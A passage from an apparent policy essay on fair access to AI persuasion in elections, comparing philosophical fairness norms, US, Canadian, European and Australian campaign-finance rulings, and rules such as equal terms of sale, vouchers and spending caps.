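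In *Should campaign finance reform aim to level the playing field?* (2019), Pevnick also rejects the goal of giving rival candidates roughly equal money. He argues that its supporters often rely on an analogy with much smaller discussions. The vote on the road is fairly close to such a discussion, so even if equal resources make sense there, they may not in a national election.

Bennett answers that more speech can leave people hearing less. If campaign spending rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, voters are unlikely to spend any more time thinking about the election, so the extra money mostly bids up the price of their attention. Suppose a voter will spend 20 minutes hearing about the road, and Daniel's AI is engaging enough to take up 18 of them, leaving two for Ruth's. Limiting Daniel's AI would then let the voter hear more of Ruth's case. But if the voter would give each side ten minutes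 anyway, the limit may only make Daniel's ten minutes less informative.

Persuasive power is a positional good, so weakening Daniel's advocate improves Ruth's chances. The usual objection to levelling down, that it helps nobody, therefore doesn't apply. But two 5-point advocates may teach voters less about the road than two 13-point ones, even though both pairs are equally fair to the groups. So it is generally better to improve Ruth's advocate than to take away Daniel's, if someone will pay for it.

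Another danger of limits, Chris Freiman argues in *Equal Political Liberties*, is that reducing people's means of capturing political power will increase their motives for capturing it. If a town official decided which groups could use which AI, for example, the builder might find it worthwhile to influence that official. This seems to be a better argument for simple rules that leave officials little discretion than for having no rules.

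### What listeners are owed

A contest can be fair to both groups and still serve the voters badly. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have equally good advocates, but 300 voters talk only to Daniel's and another 300 talk only to Ruth's. Neither group has an advantage, but all 600 voters have heard only one side.

Bennett explains why this matters with two voters choosing between a Blue party and a Red one. One hears only from pro-Blue sources, and the other hears from a variety. The first voter may know more facts, but the second is more likely to make a good choice. Each voter needs to hear a variety of arguments, so it isn't enough for every argument to be available somewhere.

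Social background and status, as well as money, affect which views people hear most. Bennett cites British figures showing that 36% of journalists had parents in higher managerial and professional jobs, compared with 9% of the population. *On Democratic Equality* argues more broadly that dominant groups can shape what other people believe and want through their status and their influence on education and culture. People may not realise they are missing a view if nobody around them has heard it either.

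Voters also differ in how well they can check what they hear. Checking the 37 or so claims the AI makes in a conversation would take about three hours at five minutes each. If seven are false, roughly the error rate in the *Levers* experiments, a voter who has time to check four at random has a 41% chance of finding nothing wrong. A retired traffic engineer might spot a false figure immediately, but someone with two jobs has to trust the AI or ignore it.

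So it isn't enough to tell voters that they are free to check claims themselves. We still blame a butcher who sells bad meat, even if his customers could have had it tested. Requiring persuaders to make sure their claims are accurate protects all their listeners, and most helps those with the least time or education. But somebody has to decide what is accurate. Bennett prefers rules that ignore the content of speech, because politicians in office could abuse a power to separate good speech from bad.

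Voters can also reasonably ask for an easy way to hear the other side. They have a weaker claim to equal exposure to both sides, because some people don't want to hear about politics, and a town that made everyone listen to both advocates would treat them worse than the builder does.

### Five possible norms

People who say that access to AI persuasion should be fair could have at least five different norms in mind.

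Equal capacity means that any two groups could shift the same audience by the same amount. The builder's purchase violates this norm, but so does Ruth's natural talent. A ban on all campaigning would satisfy it.

Equal opportunity for influence means that equally able and motivated people have similar chances of affecting a decision, whatever their wealth or social position and whatever use they make of those chances. Knight and Johnson would add that everyone must be able to argue well enough to persuade others.

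Under a sufficient minimum, everyone can put their case well enough for others to hear and understand it, and inequality above that level doesn't matter. If a 5-point advocate is good enough to explain the case against the road, Ruth's group has no complaint about Daniel's. But "good enough" may depend on the competition, since an advocate that could hold voters' attention last year may lose it to a better one this year.

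Influence is in proportion to support when every group has the same persuasive capacity per supporter. Christoph Vanberg's *"One Man, One Dollar"?* (2008) describes a common argument of this kind, that limits on campaign contributions make candidates' funds reflect public support more accurately. This norm disadvantages new ideas, which start with few supporters and need persuasion to gain more.

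No domination means nobody can decide as they please who gets to persuade or what an audience hears, unless the people affected can effectively challenge the decision. The builder probably doesn't dominate anyone as long as Ruth's group can answer. A supplier that could switch off either group's AI at will would violate the norm even if it never switched one off.

The norms give different verdicts on variations of the road case:

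| Case | Equal capacity | Equal opportunity | Sufficient minimum | Proportion to support | No domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder buys Daniel's group a better AI | Violated | Violated | Probably met | Violated | Probably met |
| Nobody has AI, but Ruth is a brilliant speaker | Violated | Met | Met | Violated | Met |
| Both have the same AI, but Daniel's group has 900 members and Ruth's has 100 | Met | Unclear | Met | Violated | Met |
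| Both have the same AI, and its supplier can withdraw it at will | Met | Met | Met | Met | Violated |
| Nobody may campaign | Met | Met | Violated | Met | Depends on who imposed the ban |

When groups differ in size, equal opportunity can mean equality between the groups or between their members. Ruth's and Daniel's groups have the same AI to argue for them, but Ruth's has 100 members and Daniel's has 900, so each of Ruth's members has nine times as large a share in an advocate as each of Daniel's.

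## What campaign-finance law accepts as a reason to limit spending

A legislature that banned the builder from buying Daniel's group a better AI would have to defend the ban in court. Judges accept only some reasons for limiting political speech, and those reasons differ by country. The US Supreme Court accepts only the prevention of corruption. Courts in Canada, Australia and Europe have also let legislatures limit political money to stop the rich from dominating public debate.

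### Five reasons to limit political money

Suppose the head of an AI company spends $10 million on AI conversations with voters in support of a Senate candidate. People could object for at least five reasons.

The most familiar reason is to prevent corruption. The candidate might promise the executive something in return, such as a vote against a safety law. The anti-corruption rationale allows limits on political money only to prevent such exchanges or the appearance of them. If the candidate and the executive have no deal, the rationale gives no reason to object, however many voters the AI wins over. It protects politicians' decisions from money, but AI persuasion mostly affects voters' decisions.

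The equality rationale applies even if the candidate never learns who paid. Few other people can spend $10 million, so the executive has far more influence over the election than other citizens. This rationale could support a cap on spending, or on the number of AI conversations one person may pay for.

Others object to distortion, meaning that the amount of speech for each side doesn't reflect how many people support it. The executive's $10 million shows only one person's support for the candidate, while the same amount from 200,000 union members giving $50 each would at least show that many people supported the candidate.

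The goal of informing voters could be a reason for or against a limit. Voters who hear only the executive's side may choose badly. But if they knew nothing about the candidate beforehand, and the AI's claims were accurate, a limit would leave them knowing less.

Finally, some people want lawmakers' decisions to match their voters' wishes, which scholars call alignment. They would object if the senator later followed the executive's wishes instead, even without a deal.

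### How the US Supreme Court narrowed the list

American law on campaign-finance limits begins with *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had limited both what people could give to candidates (contributions) and what they could spend on campaigning themselves (expenditures). The Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits and struck down the expenditure limits.

The Court reasoned that a contribution shows support for a candidate but pays for someone else's speech, and that a large one might buy a favour. An expenditure pays for the spender's own speech, so limiting it directly reduces how much people can say and how many people they can reach. Someone who spends without consulting the candidate also has less chance to make a corrupt deal. By this reasoning, $1 million worth of AI conversations is a contribution if given to a campaign and an expenditure if the spender runs them independently.

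In *Buckley*, the Court also rejected the equality rationale, calling the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Tham (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Political Equality as a Constitutional Principle*, calls the ruling infamous but still powerfully influential.

The Court came closest to accepting another reason in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), when it upheld Michigan's ban on corporations using their general funds to support or oppose candidates. It reasoned that the law helps corporations accumulate wealth that may have little to do with public support for their political ideas. The Court said it was not trying to equalise voices, but that was hard to maintain. A billionaire's wealth may have just as little to do with public support, and *Austin* left billionaires free to spend.

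In *Davis v. FEC* (2008), the Court struck down a law that let candidates accept larger donations when a rich opponent spent heavily from a personal fortune. It held that Congress had no legitimate interest in levelling electoral opportunities. Two years later, *Citizens United v. FEC* overruled *Austin*, which had stood for 20 years, and let corporations spend without limit on independent campaigning. The majority held that independent spending doesn't corrupt politicians, even if it wins the spender influence or access. A lower court soon applied this reasoning to groups that collect donations for independent campaigning, which made super PACs possible.

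The Court went further in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011). *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (Martin and Totenberg, 2026) describes the Arizona scheme as giving money to candidates who had less, in order to equalise spending. The scheme didn't limit anyone's speech, but a privately funded candidate's spending could trigger extra money for a publicly funded opponent, and the Court held that this penalised the spending.

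In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court struck down the cap on how much one person could give to all federal candidates and parties combined. The main opinion said that levelling the playing field was not an acceptable aim, "no matter how desirable it may seem" (quoted in Tham). It also defined corruption narrowly, as a direct exchange of money for an official act.

The Court relied on that definition in 2022, when it sided with Senator Ted Cruz and struck down a limit on using donations made after an election to repay a candidate's own loans to the campaign. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the decision would permit "all the sordid bargains Congress thought right to stop", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Sen. Ted Cruz in campaign finance case* (2022).

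### The 2026 ruling on party spending

The most recent of these rulings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al.* (*NRSC v. FEC*), decided on 30 June 2026. It concerned money that political parties spend in coordination with their candidates, such as on an ad planned with the campaign. Parties could already spend unlimited amounts independently, but a national party's limit for coordinated spending was between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House candidate, and up to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate in the largest state.

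The Court had upheld these limits in 2001 in *Colorado II*. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the appeals court rejected the new challenge in 2024 because it felt bound by that precedent. The Trump administration then sided with the challengers, so the Supreme Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the limits. The Court struck them down 6–3 and overruled *Colorado II*.

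Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion considers four possible reasons for the limits. Congress had originally wanted to reduce wasteful campaign spending, but Kavanaugh wrote that it may not decide how much political speech is too much, or restrict spending to level the playing field. He also rejected the aim of stopping parties from influencing their own candidates, because such influence is an ordinary part of politics. *Colorado II* had accepted limits that stopped donors from gaining undue influence over officeholders, but the U.S. Supreme Court now rejected that reason too, reasoning that influence, access and gratitude aren't corruption. It recognised "only one legitimate governmental interest", preventing corruption or its appearance, and defined corruption narrowly as "dollars for political favors".

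The fourth reason was that donors might use parties to get around the limit on gifts to candidates. The majority accepted the aim of preventing this but held that three other rules already served it. Each donor may give a candidate only $7,000 over a primary and general election. If a donor tells a party to pass money to a particular candidate, the money counts towards that $7,000. Parties and candidates must also disclose the money they receive and spend. The majority added that most states let parties coordinate freely with state candidates, and that no evidence of corruption had emerged in those states.

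Kagan's dissent shows how a donor could evade the $7,000 limit without breaking any of these rules. A presidential candidate can set up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and 50 state parties. One donor can then write the committee a cheque for $551,300, with $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties often send their shares straight to the national party, sometimes on the same day. With no limit on coordinated spending, the national party can use the money to pay for the candidate's ads, rent and catering. Kagan notes that the party in this case had acted more as a source of money than as a partner. It replied "Received. Will process" when a campaign sent it the bill for an ad the campaign had made itself.

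Kavanaugh answered that the party might spend the money on somebody else, and that a donor's hope of helping one candidate isn't a corrupt deal. Kagan has the better argument here, because a candidate could promise a favour in return for a cheque to the joint committee, and the donor would never have to say where the money should go. Bribery law forbids that deal, but such deals are hard to prove, which is a large part of the reason for limiting contributions.

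The ruling lets a party and its candidate run an AI campaign together, sharing scripts and voter lists, with the party paying for all of it. At $3 a conversation, the $7,000 a donor may give a candidate directly buys about 2,300 conversations. A $551,300 cheque to the party buys about 184,000 if the party spends it all on that candidate. The ruling didn't address limits on outside groups that coordinate with candidates, so super PACs still can't do the same.

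The majority and the dissent disagreed about how to prevent corruption, but neither defended the limits as a way to make political influence more equal. If the dissenters had won, the decision still wouldn't have established that Congress may limit AI persuasion to equalize influence.

### How a limit on AI persuasion would fare in a US court

If Congress barred anyone from holding more than 100,000 AI conversations with voters before an election, so that rich campaigns couldn't dominate, the government would have a hard time defending the law.

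A government defending a spending limit could argue that a machine's words aren't protected speech. But a campaign chooses the candidate, writes the instructions and pays for the conversations, much as it directs a consultant who writes its ads. Voters also have an interest in hearing what the campaign says. A court could rule differently on an AI that acted without anyone's direction, but campaigns haven't used AI that way so far.

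If the government admitted that its aim was equality, *Buckley*, *Davis* and *NRSC* would all count against it. If it claimed to be preventing corruption, it would have to explain how talking to voters amounts to bribing a politician. *Citizens United* rejects that claim for independent groups, and the law already treats the costs of groups that work with a candidate as contributions.

The government might have a stronger case if it argued that AI is unusually persuasive, since AI out-persuaded expert humans in experiments. But being persuasive is a strange reason for a speaker to lose protection. The evidence from real elections is also limited, because so few voters have replied to campaign chatbots. In *NRSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that it has "never accepted mere conjecture" as a reason to limit political speech.

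The law would therefore almost certainly fail before the present Court. Other laws would have a better chance if they had a different purpose:

| Law | Purpose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a group's independent AI conversations | Equality | Fails |
| Free AI for a candidate whenever a rival spends more | Equality | Fails, as in Arizona |
| Limit on AI services that a company gives a candidate | Preventing corruption | Survives |
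| Public reports of spending on AI persuasion | Preventing corruption, informing voters | Probably survives |
| Duty to tell voters who is paying for a chatbot | Informing voters | Probably survives |
| Ban on automated calls to people who haven't agreed to them | Privacy | Probably survives |
| Ban on lying about when or how to vote | Protecting the vote | Probably survives |
| Ban on all false political claims | Informing voters | Probably fails |

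Disclosure rules have the strongest support. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld rules requiring political advertisers to identify themselves and report their spending. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is an AI resembles those rules, although the notice would have to be short and factual.

A law can restrict a persuasive technology without aiming at equality. Congress, for example, has long restricted automated calls to mobile phones. In 2020 political consultants asked the Supreme Court to let them make such calls, but the Court left the restriction in place. In 2024 regulators confirmed that the same law covers AI-generated voices. The law protects people from unwanted calls, whoever makes them. It might also reduce the advantage of campaigns that can afford millions of calls, but it would not limit a rich group calling only people who had agreed to it.

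Laws against deception are riskier because the First Amendment protects many false statements. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. A narrow ban on lies about polling dates is safer because officials can easily check the date and such a lie can keep someone from voting.

### Countries that accept equality as a reason

Canadian courts also treat political spending as a form of expression. But the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits on rights, so a court can uphold a spending limit even after finding that it restricts speech. The government must show that its aim is important, that the limit serves that aim and restricts the right as little as reasonably possible, and that the benefits outweigh the harm.

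In *Harper v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2004), future prime minister Stephen Harper challenged limits of $150,000 nationally and $3,000 in any one district on election advertising by "third parties", meaning anyone other than candidates and parties. The government conceded that the limits restricted free expression. Six of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges still upheld them, partly because they promoted equality in political debate and stopped the wealthy from dominating it, an aim that American courts reject. Justice Bastarache wrote that the limits sought to create "a level playing field", according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Harper v Canada (2004)*.

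The judges reasoned that attention is scarce. One of them, in an earlier case quoted in *Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc. v. Ontario (Attorney General)* (Court of Appeal for Ontario, 2023), compared a dominant speaker to somebody who "yells" and makes it harder for others to take part. On this view, a spending limit can protect some people's speech while restricting others'. The American cases treat a limit mainly as a loss to the person who wants to speak.

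A cap in dollars works less well as persuasion gets cheaper. At $3 a conversation, a group that spent the full $150,000 allowed in Harper could pay for 50,000 conversations. If it already had willing listeners and paid only for the AI, at 5 cents a conversation, it could pay for 3 million. A country that wanted to keep a cap's original effect would have to lower it or limit the conversations directly. It would also have to decide whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as advertising.

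A court that accepts equality as a reason to limit spending may still reject a particular limit. Ontario had limited third parties to $600,000 of political advertising in the six months before an election campaign. In 2021 it extended this period to 12 months without raising the amount. A judge found that the change violated free expression. The province then passed the law again using the Charter's "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature override some rights, including free expression, for up to five years. The clause can't override the right to vote, so teachers' unions and a group called Working Families challenged the law again, arguing that it violated that right.

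The challengers won in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025), by five votes to four. The majority held that the right to vote includes a right to be informed, and that a spending limit violates it if it gives some speakers a "disproportionate voice". Ontario's law would have let political parties drown out everyone else for a year, because they had no limit for the first six months and could then spend $1 million. York University's *The Right to Know* (2025) adds that the majority found no other Canadian jurisdiction that limited this advertising for more than five months before a campaign.

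Two of the dissenters thought that the right to vote guarantees a chance to take part, not a balanced debate. The other two wanted to keep the right to vote separate from freedom of expression. The majority, though, treated concern about dominant voices as a reason to strike down a limit. A law that capped AI persuasion by unions and charities but not by parties could be struck down for the same reason.

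In the same case, the organisation Democracy Watch argued that the law shouldn't treat unions like a few rich businesses, because unions speak for thousands of members who couldn't afford to campaign alone. The Court of Appeal for Ontario rejected this argument. It said the constitution didn't require different treatment, which in effect meant that the law didn't have to give groups influence in proportion to their support.

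The European Court of Human Rights accepted a stricter rule in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013). Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio. As Lewis explains, the ban stopped an animal rights group from broadcasting an ad about the treatment of captive primates. The ACE Project, an online reference on elections, quotes the court's view that the ban could protect democracy from "powerful financial groups with advantageous access to influential media". The judges upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The court had often ruled against such bans before, partly because small parties may have no other way to get on television.

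The ban applied to rich and poor groups alike, so the court didn't have to decide how much money was too much. It also covered only broadcasting, which the judges considered especially powerful, and left the group free to use newspapers and the internet. A government could defend a ban on paid AI conversations similarly if it could show that such conversations had an influence comparable to broadcasting's. The laboratory results would support its case, but the low reply rates would weaken it.

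Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, but its High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication. In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), a property developer challenged state laws that capped political donations and banned donations from developers. The court upheld both. Twomey (2015) notes that the court took a broader view of corruption than the US Supreme Court does. The court also valued equality directly. Four judges treated an equal opportunity to take part in politics as part of the constitutional system, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *High Court upholds validity of ban on developer donations to political campaigns*.

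One judge, Justice Nettle, thought it arbitrary to single out developers. The majority's reasoning could help justify similar limits on AI suppliers, whose profits, like developers', may depend on a few government decisions. But the ban covered donations, so a supplier could obey a similar ban and still influence voters through its chatbot's answers.

These courts differ largely in what they require the government to prove. In *Harper*, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a "reasoned apprehension" that unlimited advertising would make elections unfair, because the harm is hard to measure. American judges treat missing evidence as a reason to strike a limit down. Even an effect that decides a close race can be hard to detect, so a Canadian legislature could act on the AI experiments long before an American one could.

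### Whether corruption is really about inequality

American legal scholars disagree about whether corruption and inequality are separate problems. In *Corruption, Equality, and Campaign Finance Reform* (1994), David Strauss argued that much of what people call corruption is a form of inequality. If every citizen had the same amount of money to give to candidates and could spend it on nothing else, a politician who supported a bill to attract donations would be doing much the same as one who supported it to attract votes. In Strauss's view, the real system is objectionable largely because some people have far more to give.

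The argument works well for laws that affect many people, but less well for private favours. If a senator secretly arranged a government contract for one donor, most people would call that corrupt even if everyone had the same amount to give. Strauss himself thought that equal donations would leave some problems unsolved, such as the power of organised interest groups.

Richard Hasen accepts that the real issue is equality and wants courts to say so. In *Plutocrats United* (2016), he proposed limits on what any one person could give or spend in federal elections, with an exception for the press. AI would make that exception hard to apply. A chatbot that answers voters' questions resembles a newspaper in some ways, so its supplier might claim the same freedom to favour a candidate.

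Lawrence Lessig tried to find an argument that could persuade judges who reject equality as a reason to limit spending. In *Republic, Lost* (2011), he argued that Congress suffers from "dependence corruption". The American founders wanted Congress to depend on the people alone, but its members also depend on the small number of people who pay for campaigns. This can corrupt Congress as an institution even if no member takes a bribe. Hasen objected that this is really an equality argument, since dependence on donors would matter much less if all citizens gave equally. Lessig replied that the problem is whom Congress depends on, not how much anyone can say.

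Lessig's idea of dependence corruption fits AI suppliers better than bribery does. If members of Congress could win elections only with one company's model, they would depend on that company even if it never gave them money. But the Supreme Court rejected a broad definition of corruption in *McCutcheon* and again in *NRSC*, so the idea has failed in the court Lessig meant to persuade.

In *Aligning Campaign Finance Law* (2015), Nicholas Stephanopoulos argued that campaign-finance law should instead aim to make government policy match what voters want. He cited research showing that politicians' views are often closer to their donors' than to their voters'. Courts could use data to test for this alignment, and achieving it doesn't require everyone to have equal influence. But alignment is not always good, because a majority can want something wrong or unjust.

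AI exposes a further weakness in the aim of aligning policy with voters' views. In Kunievsky's model, policy never goes against a majority, but only because the elite pays for the persuasion needed to win one. Anyone who cites alignment as a reason to limit AI persuasion therefore also has to say which ways of forming an opinion are acceptable.

Other critics think all these theories give the government too much power. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, argued in *Unfree Speech* (2001) that limits on money favour incumbents and people with other kinds of influence, such as celebrities and journalists. He has a point about incumbents, who write the rules. Ontario's government passed its limit shortly before it faced re-election, and the limit applied to unions that campaigned on government policy. But this is a better reason for judges to examine limits closely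 than to reject equality as an aim.

### Whether an AI agent is a volunteer or a purchase

American law treats time differently from money. If Ruth supports a candidate for Congress, she can give the campaign at most $3,500 per election, but she can work for it without pay for as long as she likes. At $40 an hour, the price of a hired canvasser in the earlier example, 88 hours of her work would be worth more than the limit, yet none of it counts as a contribution. If somebody else pays her to work for the campaign, the payment does count.

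An AI agent also works without pay, but it isn't a person giving up free time, and somebody usually pays to run it. Some cases are easy to classify. If Ruth uses a chatbot to improve her spelling and then writes to voters herself, she is volunteering with a better tool. If a donor pays $100,000 for agents to work under the campaign's direction, the donor is making a contribution far above the limit. If an AI company gives a candidate free agents that it would normally charge for, it is making an in-kind contribution, which federal law forbids corporations to make to candidates.

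The hard case is when Ruth volunteers for an hour, sets up an agent on her own account and leaves it to hold 10,000 conversations overnight. Under existing rules, she has a good argument that none of this counts. Since 2006 the Federal Election Commission has exempted an individual's unpaid campaigning on the internet, including the computers and software they use for it. The commission had in mind people who wrote blogs and forwarded emails, but the exemption's wording could also cover an agent that does the work of hundreds of canvassers.

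There are good reasons to protect Ruth. She is acting on her own opinions, and a rule that made her report every AI subscription would discourage ordinary people more than professionals. The present exemption mostly helps people who have free evenings to volunteer, and an agent could give people with two jobs a way to take part too.

The exemption for volunteers' time makes sense partly because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. If a rich volunteer pays someone else to give up an evening for the campaign, the payment counts as a contribution. Unpaid hours are also a sign of real support, whereas ten thousand AI conversations run overnight show only that one supporter had an account. If those conversations counted as volunteering, a rich supporter could pay for a thousand times as many and still claim to be giving only time.

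So the law should treat the agent's work as spending when it holds conversations without the volunteer, and as volunteering when a person holds them with its help. A small allowance would protect people like Ruth. Federal law already exempts up to $1,000 of food, drink and invitations for each candidate in an election when volunteers host campaign events at home.

This would do less for equality than it seems to, because the law generally values an in-kind gift at its normal market price. At 5 cents a conversation, a supporter could give a campaign 70,000 AI conversations within the $3,500 limit. Hiring canvassers to have the same number would cost $700,000. The campaign would still have to find 70,000 people willing to talk, and anything a supporter paid toward finding them would also be subject to the limit. But contribution limits don't apply to independent spending, so a supporter who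 didn't coordinate with the campaign could pay for as many conversations as people were willing to have.

Ontario's rules leave a similar gap. According to the Court of Appeal for Ontario, the province's definition of political advertising excludes an individual's own political views shared online on a non-commercial basis. The exclusion would clearly cover Ruth's posts if she lived there and wrote 100 of them herself. If her agent made up its own arguments for 10,000 strangers, a court would have to decide whether they were still her personal views.

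## Rules that could govern access to AI persuasion tools

A rule on AI persuasion that the courts would uphold may still not work. Legislators could regulate how suppliers sell the tools, what campaigns spend on them, what the messages look like or what help listeners get. These options can be compared on four tests: which inequality a rule reduces, how much speech it restricts, whether it still works when anyone can run an open-weight model, and whether it protects politicians already in office.

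The earlier example of the movement and the lobby gives a rough measure of the first. If an AI conversation costs $1, the movement, with $100,000 and 40,000 volunteer conversations, gets 12% of the success against the lobby's $1 million.

### Equal terms of sale

American television rules offer a model. Broadcasters must give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime (Congressional Research Service, 2004). They must also give rival candidates equal opportunities, which the broadcasting regulator, the FCC (2022), explains as comparable time and placement for any opponent who asks. Shortly before an election, they must charge candidates the same rate that their best commercial customer pays. Outside groups don't get this discount, called the "lowest unit charge".

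An AI supplier could have the same three duties. It would not be allowed to turn candidates away. If it sold one Senate candidate a specially trained model, it would have to offer the opponent one on the same terms. A candidate who bought 1,000 conversations would pay the same price per conversation as a customer who bought a million.

The price rule would probably achieve the least. Most of the cost of a conversation is finding the listener, so even free AI would make it only 1% or 2% cheaper. If the lobby pays $1 per conversation because of a volume discount and the movement pays $1.20, giving the movement the lobby's price would raise its share of success from 11% to 12%. The duty to offer everyone the same model would matter more if a supplier reserved a much better one for chosen customers.

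It would be dangerous to copy the broadcasting rule that bars stations from censoring or rejecting a candidate's ad. The FCC doesn't check whether these ads are true. An AI supplier bound by the same rule would have to let its model argue a candidate's falsehoods in private conversations, where opponents couldn't hear them and reply.

Special rates also tend to spread beyond the people they were meant for. In March 2026 an FCC office extended the candidates' discount to ads that parties coordinate with candidates, and to joint fundraising committees that include a candidate. Four Democrats sued and won in an appeals court. Whitehurst's *Supreme Court grants Republican emergency appeal on TV ad rates before midterms* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court then put that ruling on hold. The appeals court next ordered the FCC to finish its review within days. Roll Call's *Political ad rates case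 frozen through midterms* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court blocked that order too, three weeks before the midterms.

The wider discount helped Republicans more because their national party had much more cash, whereas individual candidates often held the Democrats' money. Super PACs could also gain from it. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), which supported the Democrats in court, says that since 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has let super PACs join fundraising committees with candidates. A committee with one candidate and several super PACs could then buy ads at a rate Congress intended for the candidate.

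A right to AI on equal terms would raise the same problem. Limiting it to candidates would exclude Ruth's group, which is campaigning about a road rather than for office, but extending it to everyone would also give it to the lobby.

The FEC has also decided when a company may give campaigns a free service, which normally counts as an illegal corporate contribution. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018) allowed Microsoft to give candidates and parties extra protection against hackers at no charge, because the company would offer it on a nonpartisan basis and had business reasons for doing so. A hacked campaign could damage Microsoft's reputation, and the company would collect valuable data about threats. Goodwill alone wouldn't have been enough, since the commission told CompuServe in 1996 that it couldn't give campaigns free online bulletin boards in return for publicity.

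Critics thought almost any company could find a business reason to give campaigns free services. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC comment on AO 2018-11* (2018) warned that Facebook could justify free consulting for campaigns in the same way. Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018) quotes a description of the opinion as "a loophole you could drive a truck through". The following year, the FEC let another security firm offer campaigns discounts, provided others could get them too, according to The Washington Times (2019).

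An AI supplier could try the same argument. It might offer every candidate free conversations with voters and say the data it collected were worth the cost. That would make the candidates more equal, but they would all depend on a company they might have to regulate. The business-reasons test also doesn't prevent bulk discounts. In an earlier opinion, the FEC let AT&T charge political committees less for text-message services partly because of the volume of transactions AT&T expected.

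Requiring suppliers to offer all campaigners equal terms doesn't restrict what campaigners can say, but it forces suppliers to serve people they would rather refuse. American courts accept such duties for broadcasters, who use scarce public airwaves, but might not accept them for AI companies. Open-weight models make the rule less necessary, since nobody can withhold them. The rule also gives incumbents little protection, because challengers get the same terms.

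### Public money and public airtime

Governments can also help the weaker side by funding it. Seattle sends each eligible resident four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. To redeem them, candidates must collect small donations and signatures and accept spending limits. Griffith and Noonen compared Seattle with similar cities and found that the vouchers greatly increased the number of donors and brought in more candidates.

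A town could issue vouchers for AI persuasion in the same way. If each of Ruth's 500 members had $100 to assign, her group would have $50,000, enough for about 16,700 conversations at $3 each. Daniel's group, which is the same size, would have the same amount. The builder could still pay for a better AI, but Ruth's group would no longer be limited to what it could afford on its own. Seattle's vouchers likewise did not limit outside spending. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's campaign in the city council elections, and most of the candidates the group supported lost.

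Britain helps parties and candidates reach voters instead of giving them money. Parties that contest enough seats get free election broadcasts on television and radio, where they can't buy ads, and parliamentary candidates can send voters one election mailing without paying postage. This approach suits AI persuasion because a free mailing with a link to a candidate's chatbot could be worth more to the candidate than the chatbot itself.

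Who benefits from free airtime depends on the formula for sharing it out. In Brazil, candidates for mayor get free airtime according to their coalition's strength in the national Congress (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017, *Money and Politics*). This helps a poor candidate from a big party but does little for a new party. Vouchers help newcomers more, since residents can assign them to someone who has never run before, although well-known candidates will find it easier to collect them.

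Public provision doesn't silence anyone, and it works just as well if some campaigns run open-weight models. Taxpayers bear the main cost, and some will object to paying for arguments they dislike. It can also fail if it is too small. If each side gets $10,000 and the lobby already has $1 million, the movement's share rises by less than one percentage point.

### Spending caps

A cap on spending limits the richer side. The best studies have found that caps hurt incumbents, although critics such as Bradley Smith expect caps to protect them.

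Brazil capped spending in mayoral elections after a huge corruption scandal. A town's limit was either 100,000 reais (about $30,000) or 70% of the most that any candidate there had spent in the previous election, whichever was higher. Officials then adjusted the limits for inflation, raising the fixed one by 8% and the one based on past spending by 34%. Towns just on either side of the dividing line therefore had similar past spending, but their limits differed by about a quarter.

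By comparing these towns, Avis and colleagues estimated that a 25% lower limit attracted 9% more candidates, who were on average 40% less wealthy, and reduced mayors' chances of re-election by 11 percentage points. In their published 2022 article, they also conclude that stricter limits brought in candidates who relied less on their own money.

The working paper used a model to explain why incumbents lost ground. Incumbents raise money more easily than challengers, so they reach the cap more often, and the cap also encourages more people to run against them. In the researchers' simulations, halving a limit of 100,000 reais cut the average incumbent's vote share by 6 points, but by only 3 if no new candidates could enter. The researchers also found that the candidates who raised money most easily would tend to win fewer votes than others if everyone spent the same.

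Fouirnaies found a similar pattern in Britain, using records of more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2019. Some changes to the spending formula raised the limit in some constituencies but not others, so he could compare the two. Where the limit rose, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising. Fewer people ran, elections became less competitive, and incumbents' advantages grew. The higher limits mostly hurt Labour candidates.

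A spending cap affects only those who would otherwise exceed it. CEPR, a network of economists, reports that British candidates recently spent about a third of the legal maximum on average, compared with three quarters before the First World War. The cap may still be working, because it is meant to restrain the few who can afford far more than everyone else. A more serious problem is that donors can move their money to groups the cap doesn't cover. Brazil has no political action committees, so donors there couldn't respond to the cap by paying a super PAC, as donors in the United States could.

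The table compares a cap with the other rules discussed so far, using the movement and the lobby as examples. In the voucher row, the public assigns $600,000 to the movement and $400,000 to the lobby.

| Rule | Movement's conversations | Lobby's conversations | Movement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the lobby gets a bulk discount | 123,000 | 1,000,000 | 11% |
| Same price for both | 140,000 | 1,000,000 | 12% |
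| $500,000 of public money for each side | 640,000 | 1,500,000 | 30% |
| $1 million of vouchers | 740,000 | 1,400,000 | 35% |
| Cap of $300,000 a side | 140,000 | 300,000 | 32% |
| Cap of $100,000 a side | 140,000 | 100,000 | 58% |

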